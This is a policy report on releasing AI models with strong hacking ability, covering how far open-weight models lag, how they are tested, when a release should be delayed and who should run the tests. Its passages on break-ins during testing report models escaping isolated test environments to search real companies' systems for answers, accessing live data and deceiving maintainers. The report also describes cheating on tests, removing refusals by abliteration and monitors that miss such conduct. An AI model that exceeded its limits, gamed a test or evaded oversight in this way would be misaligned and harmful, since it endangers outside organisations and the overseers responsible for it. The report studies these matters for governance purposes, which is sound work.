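Tighter controls also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. After the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

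OpenAI's own test supports the complaint about refusals, since Blue users got help with only 2 percent of the advanced requests. The comparison with attackers is less certain, because an open-weight model that never refuses may still be worse at hacking, as Kimi K3 was on ExploitBench in July. A weaker model may be good enough for simpler attacks, though.

OpenAI responds that people who need more can apply for Red. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, which tested GPT-5.6-Cyber early, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of on-and-off effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. But it suggests that a defender limited to Blue could be missing a lot, and that a slow or overly strict approval process would use up much of the head start.

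## Can restrictions work when open-weight models follow?

The head start from a staged release ends when anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking. In 2026 that has usually taken four to seven months. Whether such a short delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much defenders can fix in that time.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

When Anthropic learned of the Fable 5 bypass in June, it could switch the model off and bring it back with a new classifier. Developers cannot do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Developers have no accounts to vet or close, and users can share copies.

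An open-weight model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that too. Anthropic's researchers did so with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. They used abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. CAISI found the previous version, GLM-5.2, somewhat harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but noted that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards.

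Attackers often don't need to go to this trouble. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Honest users also benefit from developers' lack of control over open-weight models. A company can run one without sending data to anyone and without the risk that the developer will withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

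### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) first used ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns partial credit as it moves through the stages of an attack: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, so its whole score came from partial progress. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

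The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. That one success shows that a downloadable model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this ability is no longer limited to a few closed models. However, AISI had deliberately built a route to the goal into this undefended network.

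The testers compared Kimi K3 with closed models whose safeguards they had switched off, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For someone without a jailbreak, the closed models' lead was therefore smaller in practice than in the tests, and Kimi K3 may even have been more useful.

The other caveat is that CAISI had only one test, ExploitBench, for calculating Kimi K3's overall hacking score. CAISI uses this score to compare models over time and usually calculates it from many tests, so the margin of error is wider for Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 is better at other kinds of hacking than at writing exploits, the score understates its ability.

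The Decoder (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway. The assessment therefore gave defenders advance warning but had no visible effect on the release.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI estimates the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches and counting the months between their releases. The lag was four to seven months for the models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 give similar figures.

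| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5 months |
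| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

The Kimi K3 row compares its average of 17 steps with Opus 4.6's 16. The last row uses Anthropic's own test, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may gain if people see open-weight models as dangerous. But the result also means that by the end of August, a downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview, at least on this benchmark. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April.

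A reasonable estimate of the present lag is therefore about five months, but this applies to abilities that closed models had by April. GLM-5.3 has not clearly caught up with Mythos 5, which came out in June. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5 percent against 83.8. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0 for Mythos 5. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test of attack development, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

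Open-weight models also trail closed models by a wide margin on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the difference less to security knowledge than to how reliably a model keeps a long operation going after setbacks. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tasks, which use real targets, but completed none.

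Some scores may overstate the hacking ability of open-weight models. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws planted in open-source code, and in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on memorised code. In another company's test, Kimi K3 found a gap in an environment that was meant to be isolated and looked up the answers online, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Closed models also cheat and memorise, so this doesn't necessarily change how far open-weight models lag behind them.

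OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy, a hardened network, in AISI's tests. No open-weight model is known to have done so, so the lag behind the newest closed models could be longer. Z.ai's founder expects an open-weight rival to Fable by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That would be about six months after Fable 5 first appeared.

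### What a delay is worth: an illustration

Suppose defenders know of a set of flaws on the day a restricted release begins, and each remaining flaw has the same constant chance of being fixed on any given day. If the average time to a fix is *m* days, the share fixed after *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/m). The averages in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Average time to fix a flaw | Fixed after 30 days | Fixed after 150 days | Fixed after 180 days |
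|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 78% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 60 days | 39% | 92% | 95% |
| 180 days | 15% | 57% | 63% |

If defenders take an average of 60 days to fix a flaw, 8 percent of the flaws would still be open when an equally capable open-weight model appeared five months after the restricted one, which is about the present lag. If the open-weight model appeared after only one month, defenders would have fixed just 39 percent of the flaws before attackers could use it. A government could still restrict the original model for six months, but the last five would mostly inconvenience honest users.

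Faster patching can help more than a longer delay. Defenders who take an average of 20 days to patch a flaw fix more in one month than defenders who take an average of 180 days fix in five months.

Patching seems slower in practice than in the 60-day case. By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed in open-source software. If patches took 60 days on average, maintainers would have reached that share in only eight days, but Anthropic had been sending reports since at least May. Some of those reports may not need a patch, though, and attackers with an equally capable model would not find every flaw defenders had left unpatched. The illustration also leaves out new flaws that defenders find during the delay.

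### Is restriction futile?

If attackers will have the same abilities within half a year, a restriction may seem to do little except slow down defenders. Attackers may not have to wait for a better open-weight model. Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs in harder software, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. One model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus in every test. It shares its base with the weaker GLM-5, so the improvement came from later training.

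Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs help only if failures are partly due to chance.

In a more worrying test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in usage fees. Restricting the best closed models does not prevent this kind of attack, which users can block by installing the Chrome patch.

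However, Iozzo's comparison is about finding bugs, where open-weight models are closest to closed ones. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because it could write exploits, and open-weight models took more than four months to match that ability. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. On this view, each clearly stronger model gives defenders another few months to prepare, if they use the time.

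The case for restriction therefore varies by model. It was weak for the answers Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, because existing models could match those answers in Anthropic's tests. It was stronger for Mythos Preview in April, when no other available model was known to write exploits as well.

Restrictions might also lengthen the lag. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot had not responded when Business Standard reported this. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results. That would make sense if closed models' safeguards had kept useful hacking examples out of the copied outputs. A model that only vetted partners can use should be even harder to copy. But the effect may not last, since Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security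 work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Testing open-weight models before release

The American framework excludes open-weight models, so their developers have mostly decided what precautions, if any, to take before release. Two Chinese companies have tried different approaches.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their best hacking models. In the illustration where a flaw takes 60 days to fix on average, two weeks are enough to fix about 21 percent of known flaws. Z.ai also used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but this is less useful because users can remove them.

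Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November, by removing hacking-related material from its training data and training exercises. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still did better than its predecessor. The effects of filtering may last longer than those of training a model to refuse, because the model has less hidden ability to restore. But someone with the weights could train the model on hacking material, and filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders checking their own software.

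A useful test would therefore have to cover the modified versions users could make, as well as the version the developer publishes. Testers could remove the refusals, give the model a good harness and train it further on hacking tasks. They would then compare it with models that people can already download, since only the added ability creates a new danger. Kimi K3 was available for 11 days before its weights were due for release. AISI and CAISI needed only seven days to publish a limited assessment, though a fuller one would take longer.

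Testers also have to decide which attackers they are worried about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers record this decision before testing begins, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial. The scheme describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

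A model's size could change its test result, because it determines what hardware an attacker needs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires specialised servers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes, which a single powerful workstation can hold. Testers who assume a lone attacker with little money might reasonably treat Kimi K3 as less dangerous, even if the two models had the same hacking score. But hardware gets cheaper and the weights stay available, so testers would also have to consider what attackers could run several years later.

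Zhang's scheme helps testers ask a clearer question, but it doesn't define which results should stop a release. Zhang also cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

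Proposals to restrict open-weight models often have commercial or political motives as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider limiting open releases that rely on unauthorised distillation. Such limits would protect both companies from cheaper competitors. They would also depend on how a developer trained a model, not on how dangerous the model is.

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees focused on American users of Chinese open-weight models. Their recommendations, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, include keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models. These measures could protect American organisations from relying on a model they cannot trust, but they would not stop an attacker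 from downloading one. A strong American open-weight model would also be just as hard to recall.

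## Which models should be tested, when, and what result should delay a release?

Governments don't have enough skilled testers to examine every new model closely, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine. Officials can easily check how big a developer is or how much computing power it used, but neither is closely tied to hacking ability. Test scores are a better guide, but someone has to test the model to get them. A check shortly before release can also come too late, as it would have in 2026, when models from several companies broke into outside systems while they were still being tested.

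### Choosing the models

Training compute is the number of mathematical operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute a model will need, so officials can get notice months before there is a model to test.

But compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of Biden's threshold. The developer could then train the model specifically to hack, using little extra compute. Later training alone made GLM-5.1 much better at finding bugs.

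Officials could instead set a minimum score on hacking tests, as the classified American threshold does. This measures the ability that worries them, whatever the size of the model or its developer. But a developer that wants to avoid the process could skip the tests or run them badly. A fixed score also becomes outdated. If officials had set the threshold at Mythos Preview's level in April 2026, a downloadable model would have reached it by the end of August, at least on ExploitBench. After that, many of the models above the threshold would have given attackers little they didn't already have.

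Another option is to cover only models that add substantially to what attackers can already get. In July, the best open-weight model could not complete any exploit in ExploitBench, so a model that could complete several would have given attackers a clear gain. By late August, GLM-5.3 could write some exploits, so a model that could complete several would have added less.

This approach focuses testing where it can do the most good, but developers could avoid it, even unintentionally, by improving their models in small steps. Suppose the rule covers models that score at least five points above the best public model, and each new release is three points better than the last. After ten releases, the best public model is 30 points stronger, and the rule has covered none of the ten. Officials could instead compare each new model with the best one that was public six months earlier, since defenders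 have had time to respond to that model. With a release every two months, a new model would then be nine points above the baseline, so officials would test it.

They would also have to decide which models count as public. An attacker gets less from a closed model with strong safeguards than its score suggests. The best baseline is probably an open-weight model after testers have removed its refusals.

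Some rules depend on the developer's size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups and university groups a process they may not be able to afford. But a small team can download an open-weight model and train it to hack, and the team's revenue doesn't affect how dangerous the resulting model is.

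Any of these rules can miss improvements that come after release. Better tools can make a weaker model perform nearly as well as a stronger one, as Iozzo found for bug-finding. Testers should therefore give a model the best tools an attacker could plausibly add, and test it again when those tools improve.

The rules would work better together. A developer could notify the government when it starts training a model above a compute threshold. A short automated hacking test could then screen these models and any smaller model trained for security work. Only models that scored well above the public baseline would need full testing. A small developer could still avoid this process by not disclosing a specialised model.

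### Break-ins during testing

The Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July was the first of several such incidents to become public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never intended to release. Many copies of it were taking a hacking test and were supposed to work separately and offline. They got onto the internet, shared what they learned with one another and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service.

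OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents, which involved six runs and affected three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

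The first search had missed some records. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. In September, Google confirmed three break-ins from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that these also happened in a test run by Irregular, whose fictional target shared a real company's name.

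Government testing can go wrong too. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the model had deliberately been given internet access.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about OpenAI's models "going rogue". They argue that the models followed instructions and that the failure was human, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, but later concluded that its models had also behaved badly, because they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to cause harm to finish the task.

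When Anthropic recreated one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The company's checks before release had not shown that the problem was this serious. Testers should therefore measure both how well a model can hack and whether it stays within its limits.

### Checks before internal use

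The American order's 30-day window would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because that model was never going to reach trusted partners. To cover such models, a rule would have to apply when a developer starts using a model internally, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes gradual testing for models that defence and intelligence agencies want to use. Testers start in a controlled setting, then move to realistic settings where the model has few permissions and can do little damage, and raise the stakes step by step. If the model behaves worryingly, they return it to controlled testing. Developers could do the same before they let a new model use the internet or work across their own systems.

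Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and fully testing each one would slow research a great deal. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short test on each major version and a full test on any version that is clearly better at hacking than the developer's previous best.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, they might have stopped the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, although no government required it to.

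### Making the tests safer

Earlier testing will not help much if the tests cause break-ins. Switching off a model's safeguards for a test also removes protection against accidents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

Testers can't keep all of these protections, because refusals would hide the model's ability. But they can keep a monitor that only checks whether the model stays inside the test. Anthropic now uses one that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors make mistakes too. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

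Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July disclosures and resumed them under new rules. Testers should keep the model offline by default and check that it is isolated before every test. They should tell the model what is off limits, monitor it in real time and confirm that each task has a solution.

OpenAI's experience supports that last rule. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the copies discussed with one another. But the rule is hard to apply to tests like Zero Energy, where AISI deliberately did not build in a route to the goal. The most informative tests of the strongest models may also be the most likely to lead them to exceed the test's limits, so those tests need the strictest isolation.

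### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and shows who sent it. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

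The companies told the US government about their discoveries before any release and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say they did so promptly, but outsiders can't check because the companies have not published the exact dates of the discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies had been discussing the issue privately since the summer. Officials asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China could steal the work.

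Early notice was useful here because the fix takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Telling the government only 30 days before releasing the models would have left little time to prepare.

Holding back the models does not remove the danger, because anyone who steals the findings or discovers the same weaknesses independently can use them without access to either model. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives her argument some support, although a pause could still leave less material to steal.

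It would therefore make sense to require developers to report a dangerous discovery when they make it, regardless of their release plans. Coverage rules should also be based on more than a model's skill with software flaws, because a model could score modestly on a test like ExploitBench and still be very good at the mathematics behind cryptography.

### What result should delay a release?

The US government has not published a rule on which models to test, when to test them, or what result should delay a release. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that when officials finalized the voluntary tests in August, they did not immediately say what measures they would use or how they would report the results. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without announcing it. He does not name the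 models or give the reasons, so other developers cannot learn from those decisions what would count against their own models.

The simplest rule is to delay any model that scores above a fixed threshold, for example by completing a certain cyber range in more than half of its attempts. Developers would know the rule in advance, and officials would have less room to favour one company over another. But developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. The rule also doesn't account for safeguards, so it could delay a well-protected model and allow the release of a slightly weaker one that anyone can misuse.

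Officials could instead judge a model's ability together with its safeguards. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra. It announced on 1 September that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said it would still release Astra broadly soon, but would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI had also submitted Astra for government review, as CBS News reports, but nobody has to publish the result.

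This rule is closer to the risk that the public faces, but it is hard to decide how good the safeguards must be. If officials insist on safeguards that nobody can bypass, as they reportedly did in the talks over Fable 5, no strong model will pass. They could instead require safeguards that withstand a team of experts trying to find a universal jailbreak for a set number of hours. For open-weight models, they should assume that users will remove the safeguards.

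A third rule compares the harm that a delay would prevent with what it would cost. Officials would delay a release when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm a dangerous model would cause if the developer released it now, *s* is the share of that harm the delay would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the delay. The cost includes lost sales and any attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, *s* is close to zero and the delay achieves little. The weakness of this rule is that nobody knows *H* even roughly, so officials could justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable number.

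Each rule could guide a different decision. A score could determine which models get a closer look, and a judgement of ability and safeguards could determine whether a model is a concern. The comparison of harm and cost could then help set the length of the delay. Whoever decides should also write down beforehand which results would lead to a delay. Pistillo and Stix recommend that government agencies do this by setting their expectations before testing and comparing the results with them afterwards. Anthropic had no such list to go by before the June order.

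### How often a good test would be wrong

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, two of which are truly dangerous. The test is right 90 percent of the time, both for dangerous models and for harmless ones. These numbers are invented. On average, the results in a year would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Cleared by the test | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
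| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Half of the flagged models are harmless, even though the test is right 90 percent of the time. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a 10 percent error rate among them produces as many flags as the dangerous models do. The test also clears one dangerous model every five years, on average.

A second test of the flagged models would reduce the false alarms. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, 0.18 harmless models a year would fail both. But this approach would miss 0.38 dangerous models a year, about one every two and a half years. Officials could instead give every model both tests and delay any that fails either one. They would then miss a dangerous model once in 50 years, but would delay 3.4 harmless models a year.

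In practice, the two tests' errors would probably not be independent. A model that hides its ability in one test may well hide it in the other, and poor tools could lower a model's score in both. A second test therefore helps most when it works differently from the first. For example, a test on a simulated network could be followed by a search for flaws in real software.

The balance also changes as models improve. If ten of the 20 models were dangerous, the same test would flag ten, only one of them wrongly, but it would also miss one dangerous model every year.

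The example also shows how much a test result should affect the decision. Suppose a delay costs $100 million and would prevent a fifth of the harm a dangerous model would cause. A flagged model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, so the delay is worthwhile if that harm would exceed $1 billion. A cleared model has only a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, so the harm would have to exceed about $41 billion to justify the same delay. A flag is therefore a good reason for a short delay and a closer look, but a weak reason for a long ban.

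### Time limits

A delay needs a time limit because people may blame officials for an attack but are unlikely to blame them for benefits lost during the delay. The 30 days in the American order should be enough to run existing tests. AISI and CAISI needed only seven days for their limited assessment of Kimi K3. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would take about eight days if done one after another, and less if several ran at once.

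Thirty days is not enough to build a hard new test. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so testers have to prepare for the next generation of models before it arrives. If they can't finish testing in time, the developer could release the model by default unless officials give a specific reason for more time, such as a serious flaw that software makers are still patching. Otherwise, a shortage of testers could amount to a ban. But a developer might use this default to its advantage by cooperating slowly, so the thirty days should start only when testers have a working model and the information they need.

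No limit should be longer than the time open-weight models take to catch up, at present about five months.

### Retesting

Test results apply to one version of a model with one set of tools. An update may change them, as one may have done between AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview.

Developers change their models too often for a full test each time. They could run a short automated test after every update and ask for a full one if the score rises by more than chance could easily explain. Some changes, such as new training on security tasks, access to powerful new tools or weaker safeguards, should lead to retesting whatever the score. If someone finds a serious jailbreak, testers need to examine the safeguards again but may not need to repeat the hacking tests.

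Testing every few months would also catch some of the gains models make when outsiders build better tools for them, and CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release.

### Recall

If a later test goes badly, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it quickly. Anthropic's shutdown in June took only hours, but it cut off every user. A developer could often block one kind of request, limit the model to vetted users or switch off a tool instead, and shut down the whole model only if these measures failed. Developers would have to build and rehearse these options before release, and businesses would need to know which older model would take over.

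Developers can also withdraw a model from internal use. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quarantined the parameters of the research model that was mainly responsible.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example when they introduced the bill, but OpenAI would probably not have had to report it, because it happened during a test.

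## Who should run the tests, and how much should be public?

In the American scheme, the NSA helps write the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it. It has the skill and the secure buildings to do this, but it also breaks into foreign computers, which a cyber-capable model could help it do. CAISI, the civilian alternative, has little money and less independence than it had at the start of 2026. It has also stopped publishing its results, so outsiders can't check the work of either agency.

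### Comparing the candidates

The government could also assign the testing to private evaluation companies, the developers themselves, or federally funded research centres, which contractors run on its behalf. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Skill | Computing power | Secure facilities | Independence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Very high in hacking | Probably ample | Excellent, including classified networks | Independent of developers, but has its own uses for the models | Low among its critics, and probably abroad |
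| CAISI | High, but a small staff | Limited by its budget | Can do some classified work | Independent of developers, but increasingly close to the White House | Good among developers, weaker since it stopped publishing |
| Federally funded research centres | High in cybersecurity | Varies | Good | Independent of developers, but not of the agencies that fund them | Largely untested for this work |
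| Private evaluators | High | Often borrowed from developers | Mixed | Need developers' permission | Depends on what they can publish |
| Developers | Know their own models best | The most | Mixed | None | Low without outside checks |

A short test can be cheap. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. But OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching Linux for flaws, and eight such searches would use up nearly all of CAISI's annual budget. That budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

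Skilled people are harder to get than computing time. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by Associated Press, points out that an agent can reach the right final answer after making a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collect similar worries from staff at their think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, including that government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models. The institute suggests letting qualified outsiders test too, and keeping a reserve of experts who already have security clearances.

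Some tests need an agency with security clearance. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests of Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems. A private company could not simply have run those tests itself. A secure facility must also contain the model. Nolan reports that in July, models AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and deceiving software maintainers. Irregular, a private evaluator, had supplied the test environments for several of the earlier break-ins.

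Private evaluators depend on the companies they assess, which can limit their access or stop using them. Some evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Developers' own tests are useful as a first check because developers can start months before anyone else has the model. But two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, so a government has good reason not to rely on developers' tests alone.

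### The NSA's conflict of interest

Healey and Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026) explains that the United States has long used zero-days for spying and other operations, and that the NSA employs the government's main hackers. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described the agency using Anthropic's model for offensive purposes.

Suppose the NSA secretly holds ten flaws in widely used software. It receives a new model for review a month before the first partners do, and the model finds six of the ten. The agency then knows that others will probably find those six soon. It could report them so that owners get patches before the model spreads, or use them while they still work. It could also use the model to find new flaws and keep the best ones secret. These would stay useful longer if few others had the model, so the agency has a reason to judge the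 model dangerous, take the full 30 days for its review and prefer partners who are unlikely to look in the same places.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this. The order leaves the framework to set limits on how the government uses a model, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether those limits rule out spying.

The NSA also has a defensive mission, which sometimes takes priority. It warned the public about the recent advances against encryption sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. Healey and Daniel note that NSA hackers themselves wanted to tell software makers about some especially dangerous flaws.

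The NSA would still get the models if someone else ran the tests. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, need models from every American developer because nobody knows which company will lead next. According to the ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA's talks with developers in August served both the voluntary testing and the agency's own efforts to acquire models. Moving the tests elsewhere would mainly end the NSA's early access and its say over who gets a model next. A smaller change would be to keep the tests at the NSA but have separate staff run them, and forbid those staff to share a model, or the flaws it finds, with the agency's hackers.

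### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

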